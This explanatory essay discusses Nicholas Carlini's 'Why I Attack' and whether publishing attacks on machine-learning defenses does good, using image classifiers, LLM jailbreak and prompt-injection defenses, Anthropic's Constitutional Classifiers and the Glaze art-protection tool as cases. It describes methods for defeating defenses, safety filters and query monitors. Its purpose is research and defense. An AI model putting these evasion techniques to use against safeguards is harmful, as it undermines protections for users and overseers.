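# Nicholas Carlini's "Why I Attack" and the case for publishing attacks on machine learning defenses

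## What the essay argues and what prompted it

"Why I Attack" is an essay by Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who breaks machine learning systems. He published it on his website in June 2024, while he worked at Google DeepMind, to explain why he keeps attacking defenses that other researchers have built. The essay touches on whether publishing a way around a protection does more good than harm, which security researchers have argued over since at least the 1990s.

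Carlini earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018 and worked at Google Brain and then Google DeepMind. He writes on his homepage that most of his work develops attacks that demonstrate security and privacy risks. In a podcast interview, Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), he recalled that he began in conventional software security and switched to machine learning in 2016 because so few people were working on its security. In March 2025 he moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Career Update*, attributes the move partly to Carlini's frustration at the friction he met when he tried to publish his research at Google DeepMind.

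### The basic concepts

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. One example is a stop sign with a sticker that makes an image classifier label it a speed limit sign. Attackers usually compute these alterations. A classifier is a mathematical function, so an attacker with access to it can work out how the error changes with each pixel (the gradient), nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the error, and repeat. In another podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini says that the attacker chooses which quantity to raise or lower and how to do it, and that the simplest quantity usually works best because it is easy to debug.

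A defense is a method whose makers claim that it protects a model or a person from a stated kind of attack. Its threat model specifies what the attacker knows, wants and can do. A typical one for images lets the attacker see the whole model and aim for any wrong label, but change only the three lowest bits of each color value, which is at most 7 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A limit like this is necessary because an attacker who could change the image freely could turn a picture of a car into a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be the correct label.

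Threat models also protect defenders from unreasonable demands. Carlini complained in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving* that a paper claiming strong results under every threat model is almost certainly wrong, and said he would rather see something incremental done well. The limits are harder to write down for language models. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) points out that "harmful" output has no formal definition. The attacker may also be free to type anything or even retrain the model.

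Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly while under attack. For n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, a classifier f and a set S of permitted changes δ,

robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of images for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in S.

Robustness is hard to measure mainly because the definition covers every permitted change to an image. Except in small networks, nobody can check them all, so researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. A better attack might have fooled the model on more of them. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack makes a defense look more robust than it is.

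Defenses therefore need to be tested with adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defense. Carlini gives the example of a classifier whose last step, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities. If the softmax outputs a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, a standard attack has no direction to move in and stalls. The defense then looks strong, although the model is as easy to fool as before. An attacker who has read the code can keep the softmax from saturating, which restores the gradient and makes the attack work. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues similarly complained that researchers were testing language model defenses against fixed lists of attack strings, or against weak automated methods that took no account of the defense.

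### The charge and the reply

In January 2025, Carlini explained on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk why he had written the essay. He said that some people were mad at him for breaking defenses, and had told him that he did not care about humanity and wanted to make them look bad (transcript accompanying Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)*, 2025).

He did not say who they were, but he had given some people cause. In May 2024, Carlini (2024) reported in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that changing one line of code reduced the accuracy of a defense at a leading security conference to 0%. He complained that the conference had accepted a broken defense "again". In June, he had a public dispute with the makers of Glaze, a tool that artists use to keep image generators from copying their style.

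Carlini begins his reply to the charge by conceding that half of it is true. He did not pick his career by asking which job would save the most lives. If he had, he says, he would probably be a doctor or something similar, but he does not find such work fun and cannot motivate himself to do it. The interviewer similarly summed up the essay as saying that Carlini attacks systems because solving puzzles is fun, not for altruistic reasons.

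The essay defends a motive, which is a separate matter from whether attacks do any good. Whether a surgeon operates out of devotion or for the pleasure of delicate work does not determine whether the patient survives. Carlini's critics seem to have reasoned that because he does not care about people, his work must be bad for them. That does not follow, but his candor about enjoying the work is not evidence that it helps anyone, either.

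### Skill times importance

A rule for choosing what to work on connects the two claims. He told the interviewer that people should multiply how good they are at something by how much it matters, and try to make the product as large as possible. To use invented numbers, a person might have a skill of 1 in cancer research, which has an importance of 10, and a skill of 8 in attacking machine learning systems, which has an importance of 3. This person would choose cancer research if they ranked by importance alone, but the rule favors attacks, because their product is 24 and that of cancer research is 10.

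The argument depends on one person's skill varying greatly from field to field. Carlini thinks he is much better at attacks than at anything else, and says he has no evidence that he would be any good at the other 90% of things that might do more for the world. He also treats enjoyment as a cause of skill, since he suspects some brilliant people would have "zero productivity" in a job they disliked.

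If m is −3, the product is −24, and every gain in skill makes it worse. Carlini recognizes this and applies the rule only to problems whose effect is positive on balance. He has little respect for people who work on the others, since anyone can get at least zero by doing nothing. But the calculation then assumes the sign of m and can't establish it. The only support he gives the interviewer for a positive sign is his feeling that attacks generally "move things forward".

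The rule is even weaker as a guide to whether to publish. Once Carlini has found an attack, he can publish it, tell only the maker of the system, or keep quiet. His skill at finding attacks, s, is the same in all three cases, so the choice depends only on the three values of m, and the rule provides no way to determine them.

Carlini makes his ethical judgments earlier, when he decides what to look for. Asked whether he had ever left a vulnerability alone for ethical reasons, he could not think of one, or of any attack he had found and then withheld because of the harm it would cause. He tends to search only where he expects some good to come of it. That is reasonable, but it relies on his being able to predict whether an attack will help, and his love of breaking things probably makes him a less neutral judge of that.

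### The case that attacks do good

Carlini makes that claim only in pieces, across his papers, posts and other interviews. His best evidence is a change OpenAI made to its programming interface. Old settings let users shift and read the scores a model gives to possible next words, and Carlini and his coauthors used them to recover the last layer of a production model. He sent the numbers to OpenAI, which confirmed them and then restricted the interface, giving up some functionality. He told *Security Cryptography Whatever* that you know you have succeeded when you have convinced people outside security to make a change that requires them to give something up. He used much the same test in a lecture at Berkeley, according to Luca Vaudano's notes, *The security of LLMs*. The OpenAI case passes that test, but it was a favorable case because a single company controlled the flawed interface and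 could close the flaw, which nobody can do for adversarial examples in general.

Another argument for publishing attacks is that it corrects false beliefs about defenses. People who know that an attack is easy and plan to use it "are not going to write the papers", Carlini says in the Cognitive Revolution interview, so somebody else has to. His May 2024 post, for example, corrects a published claim that was wrong. How much good a correction does depends on who would have acted on the claim. If nobody was going to deploy the defense, the correction makes the literature more accurate, which is worthwhile but protects no one directly.

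People who act on such a claim can end up worse off than if they had never heard of the defense. Carlini's example is a cautious person who would have kept their pictures off the internet, but hears of a tool that promises to protect them and uploads everything. A year and a half later, the training algorithms have changed and the protection no longer works. He grants that someone who was going to post the pictures anyway loses nothing by using the tool. The size of this benefit therefore depends on how many users are cautious in this way, which he does not estimate.

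A published attack also reaches people who want to use it. That drawback needs weighing against these benefits, and how serious it is depends partly on how hard the attack would have been to find without the paper.

### Why attack is easier than defense

Carlini thinks attacking is often not hard at all. In the Metacast transcript, he says an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to stop every method. He gives the example of a program that is correct except for one line, where the programmer forgot a check. The line fails only if a value computed from a file equals one particular number out of about four billion. This will essentially never happen by accident, but an attacker can build a file that makes it happen every time, so the program's security is, in his words, "essentially zero".

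Defenders are worse off in machine learning than in software. Software engineers know the main classes of attack, but Carlini says machine learning researchers keep discovering new ones, and a defense has to hold against those too. The record with image classifiers supports him. In a talk that Willison (2024) quotes, Carlini recalls that the goal was about as simple as possible, to classify the picture correctly, and that after more than 9,000 papers the community still had a very hard time finding defenses that worked.

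The asymmetry shows up in how the two sides read the same number. A good defense for image classifiers usually reaches 50% or 60% robust accuracy, maybe 70%, against the type of attack it trained on. For the defender that is a real advance on zero. To an attacker, Carlini told Cognitive Revolution, 70% means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". The arithmetic bears him out. Each try fails with probability 0.7, so four independent tries all fail with probability 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, and the chance of at least one success is

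1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76.

At 50% robust accuracy, an attacker who makes the same four tries succeeds at least once about 94% of the time. Even at 95%, far above what he reports, an attacker needs 14 tries for a better than even chance of success.

Security researchers often measure the strength of a defense in bits, where b bits means that a single attack attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 2ᵇ. Cryptographers want about 128 bits. Defenses in ordinary software might offer 20, which gives each attempt roughly one chance in a million. Carlini said in January 2025 that the best defenses for image classifiers have one bit, because they work half the time.

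The figure of 76% assumes that the four tries are independent, each with a 30% chance of success. This is about right for an attacker who has many unrelated images and needs any one of them to get past a filter, but wrong for an attacker who needs one particular image misread. Robust accuracy is the share of images that withstand the attack, and if this image is among the 70% that do, repeating the same attack will fail every time. The chance of success therefore stays at 30% after four tries. If the attack is partly random, a second run may succeed where the first failed, and the chance for an image drawn at random lies between 30% and 76%, reaching 76% only if all images are equally hard to attack. An attacker can also do better than 76% by picking images that the model is already more likely to misread or by using a stronger attack than the one used to measure the 70%.

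Defenders can also invalidate the calculation, for example by suspending an account after the first failed attempt so that the attacker does not get three more. Carlini expects models to stay vulnerable to fairly simple attacks for a long time, and he places his hope in the systems around them. Engineers would have to design those systems so that tricking the model into one wrong answer is not enough to cause a harmful action.

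## Broken defenses for image classifiers and language models

Carlini feels that published attacks "move things forward", and ten years of them provide a way to check this. Progress could mean that researchers have become better at telling whether a defense works, or that defenses have become harder to break. The two are easy to confuse because a better test often lowers the measured robustness of the defenses it is used on.

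### Defensive distillation

In 2016, defensive distillation looked like one of the best protections against adversarial examples. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed the method. The defender trains one network, records the probability it gives each label (for example, 80% for a 7 and less for a 1), and trains a second network on those probabilities instead of the plain labels. While training both networks, the defender divides their raw scores by a number T before the softmax. The second network is then used without the division. With T set to 100, the attack Papernot's team used to test the defense succeeded on only 0.45% of images.

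Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the old attack had failed. A network trained with its scores divided by 100 compensates by producing scores about 100 times larger. In their copy, the average total size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. The old attack gave equal weight to every change in a score, even changes that didn't affect the probabilities, and the larger scores made this weakness much worse. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 again while computing the attack and made two other small changes. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, so distillation seems to have added no protection, though they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

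That same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defense did stop two known attacks. Both results can be right, because distillation stopped attacks that didn't account for it but failed against one designed to defeat it. In August, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed up with three new attacks that succeeded on every image, whether or not the network was distilled, and proposed them as a benchmark for later defenses. The next year, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) conceded that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant.

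The lesson for evaluation was that a defender who sees an attack fail should find out why before trusting the defense.

### Better tests, more broken defenses

Two years later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker who can see the whole model, and none came with a mathematical proof. Seven of them worked by disrupting the gradient that attacks follow. Some used operations that have no gradient, some added randomness, and some ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. The team found a way around each obstacle. Under their attacks, robust accuracy was 0% for four of the seven defenses, 5% and 9% for two others, and 55% for the last.

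The paper also lists warning signs readers can look for in a table of results. An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single step. An attacker who sees the model should beat one who doesn't, and an attacker who may change the image without limit should always succeed. If the results show the opposite, the attack is probably malfunctioning and the defense may offer no protection.

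One of the two defenses that left the gradient intact was adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. In symbols, the defender chooses the network's weights θ to

minimize the average over training images of [ max over δ in S of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The inner maximum is an attack. This defense kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. That was lower than the figures claimed for rival defenses, but it was real. Without the attacks on the other seven, a reader comparing published figures could easily have picked the wrong defense.

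Defenders took the criticism seriously and increasingly tried adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defense being tested. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defenses whose creators tried them rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team still got past all 13 recent defenses it tested. Often the defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense, without redesigning it for their own.

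Even a careful evaluation could go wrong. One defense that the team had expected to survive used a separate detector for each class to check the classifier's answer. Its original evaluation included an attack designed for the whole system, but that attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors, when it needed to fool only the one for the class the classifier had picked. Correcting this cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

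The defense ME-Net shows more directly how a weak attack hurts a defender. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 32% robust accuracy, whereas adversarial training alone keeps over 40% on the same kind of network. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used during training was probably too weak to produce useful examples. If so, better attacks help build better defenses, which is perhaps the clearest way attack research improves robustness.

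### Sabre

By 2024 this advice had been in print for years, but the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy still accepted Sabre, the defense that Carlini broke by changing one line of code. Diallo and Patras designed Sabre to filter noise out of an input before a classifier sees it. In one figure, they reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when an attacker may shift every pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

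No classifier can do that, as Carlini explained in his May 2024 post. Every pixel value xᵢ lies between 0 and 1, so

|xᵢ − 0.5| ≤ 0.5,

and the attacker may turn any digit into the same uniform gray square. The classifier then has nothing to go on. Whatever label it gives the square will be correct for only one of the ten digits, and since the digits are about equally common, robust accuracy can be at most about 10%. This holds for every possible defense.

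Sabre's results on a set of speech recordings were also suspicious. It was about 84% accurate when nobody attacked it and up to 96% accurate under attack. Diallo and Patras answered that their filter also removed noise from the attacked samples. Even if it did, an attacker who left the recordings unchanged would have caused more errors than the attacks in the paper.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) traces the fault to the evaluation code. A wrapper around Sabre's filter replaced its gradient with a rough estimate, a technique Carlini and his coauthors had introduced in 2018 for defenses that have no usable gradient. Sabre's filter had one, so the wrapper discarded useful information and severely weakened the attack. After Carlini changed the one line that applied the wrapper, accuracy on MNIST fell below 5% at a pixel limit of 0.3, and to 0% when he ran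 the attack for 100 steps instead of 7. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

Diallo and Patras then added a step that rounds pixel values, which their paper had not described. They wrote the rounding to have a gradient, but it pointed the wrong way almost everywhere and led attacks away from adversarial examples. This time the wrapper was needed, and Carlini added it with another one-line change. The attack then succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, though on a model he had trained himself because Diallo and Patras had not supplied one. On MNIST, where the rounding turned every pixel fully black or white, the attack succeeded only 21% of the time. But an earlier study had measured a 13% success rate against such rounding without Sabre, so the low rate on MNIST is not evidence that Sabre helped.

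A second repair in late May changed about 300 lines of code. It rounded inputs to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero, and the defense appeared to have 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini switched off the rounding while computing the attack and switched it back on for the test, and accuracy fell to 0%.

In their reply to an advance copy of the critique, Diallo and Patras said they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean picking the most effective of several existing attacks for each input. They considered attacks designed against Sabre itself outside the paper's scope. They accepted the gray-square argument in theory but said it did not guarantee that any attack method would find such changes. Many attacks on many models lack that guarantee, but here anyone can make the gray square by hand. They also objected to Carlini's use of GPT-4 to point out flaws in their figures. He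 had given it a published checklist and screenshots, then checked its answers himself.

Sabre fits poorly with the view that attacks move the field forward. The year before, the conference had accepted a similar paper that reported results for pixel shifts of 2.5 on a scale that ends at 1. Carlini had by then broken more than 30 published defenses and helped write a guide for reviewers. He says there was nothing new to learn from the third break. Researchers who follow this literature know how to test a defense, but that knowledge had not reached the people who decided what to publish.

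### Language models

It had not carried over to language models either. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in an email, file or web page so that a model working for a user obeys them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

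Every type of defense the team tested failed. Against two defenses that add instructions to the prompt, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% on a fixed set of attacks to above 95% on the team's own. Against one that trains the model on known attacks, it rose from 2% to 96%. Filters that screen text for attacks did little better, and the most resistant still let through 71%. A defense called MELON relies on a check that the attacker is supposed to know nothing about. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it, so secrecy gave only a little protection.

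The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of cases, the humans between them succeeded on every case, while an automated search succeeded on 69%. The human result combines everyone's attempts, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the software. The benchmarks also differ between defenses, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues still see a limited use for filters, since they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

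### A maker that paid for attacks

Anthropic invited people to attack its defense and then rebuilt it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one for the user's messages and one for the model's answers, trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, these filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests.

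Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. At first nobody found one. Willison was disappointed by that target because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. The Decoder reported that a public demo followed in February 2025. Anthropic later acknowledged that someone had found one universal jailbreak in its bounty program, and in May it opened a new invitation-only bounty for the classifiers on Claude Opus 4.

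The old design did worse in further testing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, including four universal jailbreaks that took 27 hours each on average. The old design had filtered answers separately from the questions. A new filter that evaluates both together roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious flaws. The final version adds a low-compute first check on the model's internal activity. In 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

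A single discovery is thin evidence for an improvement. At the old rate, testers would have found about 198 × 0.0187 ≈ 3.7 serious flaws in that many attempts. If such finds are independent, the chance of seeing one or none by luck is

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12.

The team also reports in a footnote that experts outside the bounty used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, after bounty participants had found none.

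In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (February 2026), Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues presented what they believe is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested the attack on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology prompts. Between 92% and 100% of the attempts got past the latest classifier Anthropic had deployed, and the models lost less than 5% of their performance.

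So the hours of human testing had given only an upper bound on the effort needed to break the classifiers. The classifiers are still a better example of the value of attack research than distillation was, because human attackers had to work on them for tens of hours and Anthropic learned from the attacks what to fix.

### When AI agents do the attacking

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could thoroughly test a defense, because each new defense needs an attack designed for it. They meant programs that run a fixed set of attacks, whereas an AI agent could read the defense and write its own attack.

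Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave agents the papers and code of published image defenses and asked them to produce adversarial examples. The best agent broke 21% of the real-world defenses. Another agent broke 75% of the defenses that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of the real-world ones. By March 2026, agents in *Claudini* (2026) had devised attack algorithms that beat more than 30 methods published by people. Against one safety model, the new attacks had success rates of up to 80%, compared with at most 50% for the older methods. The paper argues that every new defense should at least be tested against this kind of automated research.

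That could help with the problem Sabre exposed, since a reviewer with an agent needs less expertise and time. The agents in *Claudini* started from a library of published attacks, so the new tests built directly on earlier attack papers. The same papers would be just as useful to someone building tools for real attacks.

### Has the effort been worth it?

Image classifiers have gained little robustness. Adversarial training reached 47% robustness in 2018, and by Carlini's figures a good defense today reaches 70% at best. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that another decade of work may also fail to produce meaningful progress. They grant that newer language models resist ordinary attacks better, but most still produce harmful output for a determined attacker. Companies also patch their models without saying so,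 which protects users but prevents researchers from comparing results from year to year.

They discuss a more hopeful explanation, that progress looks slow because the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. That may be right about language models, but it doesn't explain the slow progress on the toy problem of small changes to images.

Carlini, who by his own count has spent nearly a quarter of his life breaking these defenses, has remarked that GPT-4 would be the same had the field never existed. That harsh judgment fits the work on image classifiers better than the later work on language models. OpenAI restricted its interface because of an attack he took part in, and Anthropic redesigned its classifiers because of attacks it had paid for. But Anthropic could have learned most of what it needed from private reports, so its case supports attacking defenses more than it supports publishing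 the results.

A different complaint is that attack research has held defenses back. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that reviewers let attackers assume almost anything while expecting defenses to be nearly perfect. Their example is a published attack on software that flags improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who somehow has full access to the detection model and knows a large part of a week's log of about 82,000 accesses, although a doctor who saw 20 patients every day that week would know of only 140.

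They also tried a defense that the usual rules exclude. Attackers typically send a model many nearly identical queries, so a simple monitor can watch for such queries. On an adversarially trained classifier, one such monitor caught 93 of 100 attacks that followed the gradient and 87 of 100 that used only the model's outputs. An attacker who sent enough harmless queries between the attack queries to flush the monitor's memory succeeded almost every time, but this required extra queries and a correct guess about the size of that memory. The monitor is also useless against someone who has a private copy of the model.

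Eykholt and colleagues have a good case against reviewers who would reject such a monitor because it can be beaten. Carlini's hope that safer systems can be built around vulnerable models is consistent with their argument. Their complaint applies less to the attacks on distillation, the ICLR defenses and Sabre, because those defenses were presented as making the model itself robust.

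## Glaze: attacking a tool that artists already used

Sabre was a research paper with some code attached, but Glaze had more than a million downloads when Carlini and three colleagues published an attack on it in June 2024. Their attack could therefore help or hurt working artists.

### How Glaze works

Someone can make an image generator such as Stable Diffusion imitate a particular artist's style by training it further on a few of the artist's pictures (fine-tuning). The model then draws whatever they ask for in that style. Many artists fear losing customers to these imitations.

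At the University of Chicago, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, presented a tool that artists run on their pictures before posting them. It exploits the fact that these generators do not learn from pixels directly. A component called the encoder, E, first compresses each picture into a shorter list of numbers. Glaze takes a picture x, makes a version x′ of it in a very different style, and looks for a small change δ that gives the original nearly the same numbers as x′:

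minimize ‖E(x + δ) − E(x′)‖², with δ small enough to be barely visible.

The result is an adversarial example that the artist uses against the model. A charcoal portrait still looks like charcoal to a person, but a model trained on it learns a different style.

The Glaze team tells artists on its website that cropping a picture, compressing it or adding noise to it does not break the protection. Shan and colleagues are more cautious in the original paper, where they acknowledge that Glaze is not future-proof and that people can still copy a style from older, unprotected pictures.

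Glaze has been downloaded over 1.3 million times, and thousands of artists use its free web version, according to Chicago Innovation (*UChicago SAND Lab*). The SAND Lab, which makes Glaze, also makes Nightshade. Glaze protects one artist's style, whereas Nightshade damages models trained on pictures collected without permission, by teaching the models wrong associations between words and images. *Nightshade* (2023) presents this as a way to make ignoring artists' wishes expensive. The two tools together had almost nine million downloads by June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge.

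### The attack

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze 1.1.1 and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They assumed that every picture the artist had online was protected, which is the hardest case for someone trying to copy the artist's style. They tried four ways of weakening the protection, mostly by processing the pictures with existing tools before training. The most effective, noisy upscaling, uses a standard image-enlarging model to repaint much of the picture, which removes most of the protective changes.

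The team chose five historical artists and five contemporary ones, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures by each, and generated images for ten prompts. Paid raters then compared each image with one from a model trained on the artist's unprotected pictures. Five raters judged each pair, for quality and for style in separate studies. For each artist,

success rate = votes for the image made from protected pictures / (10 prompts × 5 raters).

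A rate of 50% means that the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means that it worked.

Noisy upscaling had a median success rate above 40% against Mist and Anti-DreamBooth and about 40% against Glaze. At 40%, raters preferred the image from unprotected pictures by three votes to two, so Glaze still had some effect. When raters could pick the best of the four methods for each image, the difference vanished for most artists. But this comparison favors the attack, because it got four attempts at each image and the unprotected side got only one.

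A more damaging result for Glaze came from a test with no attack. Hönig and colleagues trained a model on glazed pictures with a popular fine-tuning script, and the success rate was 30%. The original evaluation implied 10% at most, because a rater should prefer the copy made from glazed pictures only if it succeeded, which happened 6% of the time, or if the copy made from unprotected pictures failed, which happened 4% of the time. The two evaluations asked raters different questions, but Hönig and colleagues also traced the gap to small differences between their script and the Glaze team's, and artists can't control which script a copier uses.

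The raters were not artists. Most of the artists the team approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses, though a few agreed that the attack had worked on their own style. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary people buy art too, so their judgment is relevant to whether artists lose sales. That is fair, but an art director who commissions illustrations may be harder to fool than a rater on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

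The attackers say they published to help artists decide how to protect their work. The tools visibly degrade the pictures, and an artist who trusts a broken tool may post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The attackers told the makers of all three tools about the attacks before publishing. They also note that their best methods used only techniques that existed before the tools did, so copiers may have been getting around the protection from the start.

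### The Glaze team's reply

The Glaze team thanked the attackers for testing the tool rigorously and for giving advance notice. It wrote its own version of noisy upscaling and confirmed that the method removed much of version 1's protection and some of version 2.0's. But it objected that the attack often ruins the picture. Noisy upscaling replaces many of the artist's pixels with ones generated by a model, so it destroys more of the style as it removes more of the protection. The team found the damage worst for faces, textured art and high-contrast art. Pictures with clear colors and smooth surfaces were more vulnerable to the attack, especially in styles the models had already learned well, such as anime and cartoons.

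The attackers then sent their own code, and the team updated its reply. The team acknowledged that this code produced better images than its own version had, which weakens the objection about quality, but maintained that the effect varies widely between styles and artists.

The team also released Glaze 2.1, with what it called short-term tweaks against noisy upscaling, and promised a stronger update later. It showed sample results for detailed photographs, textured art and smoother art. Hönig and colleagues accept that 2.1 protects against the specific attacks in their paper, but say that pictures glazed with earlier versions remain vulnerable and that a new attack could target 2.1.

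Both sides agree that Glaze protects some artists better than others. The Glaze team concludes that the attack does not defeat the tool for everyone. Hönig and colleagues reply that artists cannot check whether they are among those still protected. They also reject the argument that less famous artists are safer. The Glaze team had said that an earlier attack, IMPRESS, had little effect on artists who were not already famous, but noisy upscaling succeeded about as often for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%).

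The Glaze team also describes a "key difference of opinion" in its reply. It interprets the paper to mean that nobody should release a protective tool that might one day break, and that imperfect protection is worse than none. The team disagrees, because virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are useful without being future-proof, and artists are being harmed now. It says most artists understand that the struggle is ongoing and will update their tools and glaze their pictures again.

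This overstates the paper's claim. Its warning about false confidence applies only to users who would have been more cautious without the tool. Hönig and colleagues do conclude that such tools cannot reliably protect artists, and they urge the development of other measures.

On July 2, 2024, SPY Lab, the attackers' research group at ETH Zurich, responded with a post titled "Glazing over security". The group discussed the tool's security and argued that the Glaze team's actions might not be in users' best interest.

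### Did publication leave artists worse off?

Even weak protection stops people who won't make an effort to get around it. By the attackers' own figures, a copier who ran an ordinary script on glazed pictures had a 30% success rate, compared with 50% on unprotected pictures. Someone who read the paper could raise that to about 40%. Publication therefore let an unsophisticated copier remove about half of the protection that Glaze still provided. Many people who want a few pictures in somebody's style would never have experimented with ways to clean the images, and the paper gave them a simple method.

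The case for publishing is that artists can't take back a picture once they have posted it. Someone who wants to copy the artist's work can save a glazed picture today and wait for a better attack. Even if the artist replaces it with a newly glazed version, the old one may survive in an archive or on the copier's disk. The comparison with spam filters fails here because an improved filter will catch future spam, and the messages it missed earlier did little lasting harm. Every picture that an artist posts out of false confidence stays exposed, so an earlier warning leaves fewer pictures at risk.

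But the same fact counts against publication. By June 2024, artists had already posted pictures glazed with versions 1 and 2.0, and they could do nothing to protect the copies that others had saved. The paper created a risk for those pictures, and its warning could help only with pictures that artists had not yet posted.

How serious the risk was depends on whether copiers already had a way around Glaze. Soon after Glaze came out, Spawning, an organization that collects artists' requests to be left out of AI training, tried to get around it. *We tested Glaze art cloaking* reports that this took less than an hour, that Spawning told the developers, and that Spawning expected less scrupulous people to work out the method quickly. Spawning tested only eight pictures, all by Salvador Dalí, and judged the results by eye. Still, this test and the attackers' use of tools that anyone could download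 make it likely that a determined copier could have beaten Glaze in 2023, though neither shows that any copier did.

The benefit of the warning depends on whether artists change what they post. Carlini's cautious person, who uploads everything because a tool is supposed to make that safe, gains a lot from it. An artist who has to show work online to find customers gains much less. Zakuga, one such artist, told Scientific American that she would use Glaze and Nightshade for as long as she could because they were "the best solution we have now". Artists can instead put their work behind a paywall or a log-in page, but then fewer people see it. Software that blocks automated collection does not always stop large operations.

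Nobody measured how many users resemble Zakuga and how many resemble Carlini's example. The Glaze team gives no figures for its claim that most artists understand the limits, and Hönig and colleagues did not ask artists what they would have posted without the tool. The evidence on copiers is somewhat better, and it suggests that a competent person could have found nearly everything the paper revealed in an afternoon. The harm from publishing therefore looks modest, but this doesn't establish that the warning did much good.

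### Later attacks and the tools in 2026

Within months of Glaze 2.1's release, *GLEAN* (2024) reported promising results from a method for removing Glaze's protection. The method was trained on pictures that version 2.1 had protected.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a more general attack, which relies on the protection tools being available for anyone to download. A copier can run a tool on ordinary pictures, learn what its changes look like, and subtract them from an artist's work. LightShed detected 99.98% of the pictures treated with Nightshade and flagged no clean ones, and the team reports that it also works against Glaze. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) offers the explanation that the changes these tools make follow recurring patterns.

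Nightshade's creators had argued that even if companies learned to detect treated pictures, artists would still win, because the companies would leave those pictures out of training. LightShed undermines this argument because a company can use it to clean the pictures and train on them anyway.

The LightShed researchers published their method but share the code only on request and for research, according to the project page. In TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness*, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of the researchers, described the work as an opportunity to develop protections jointly.

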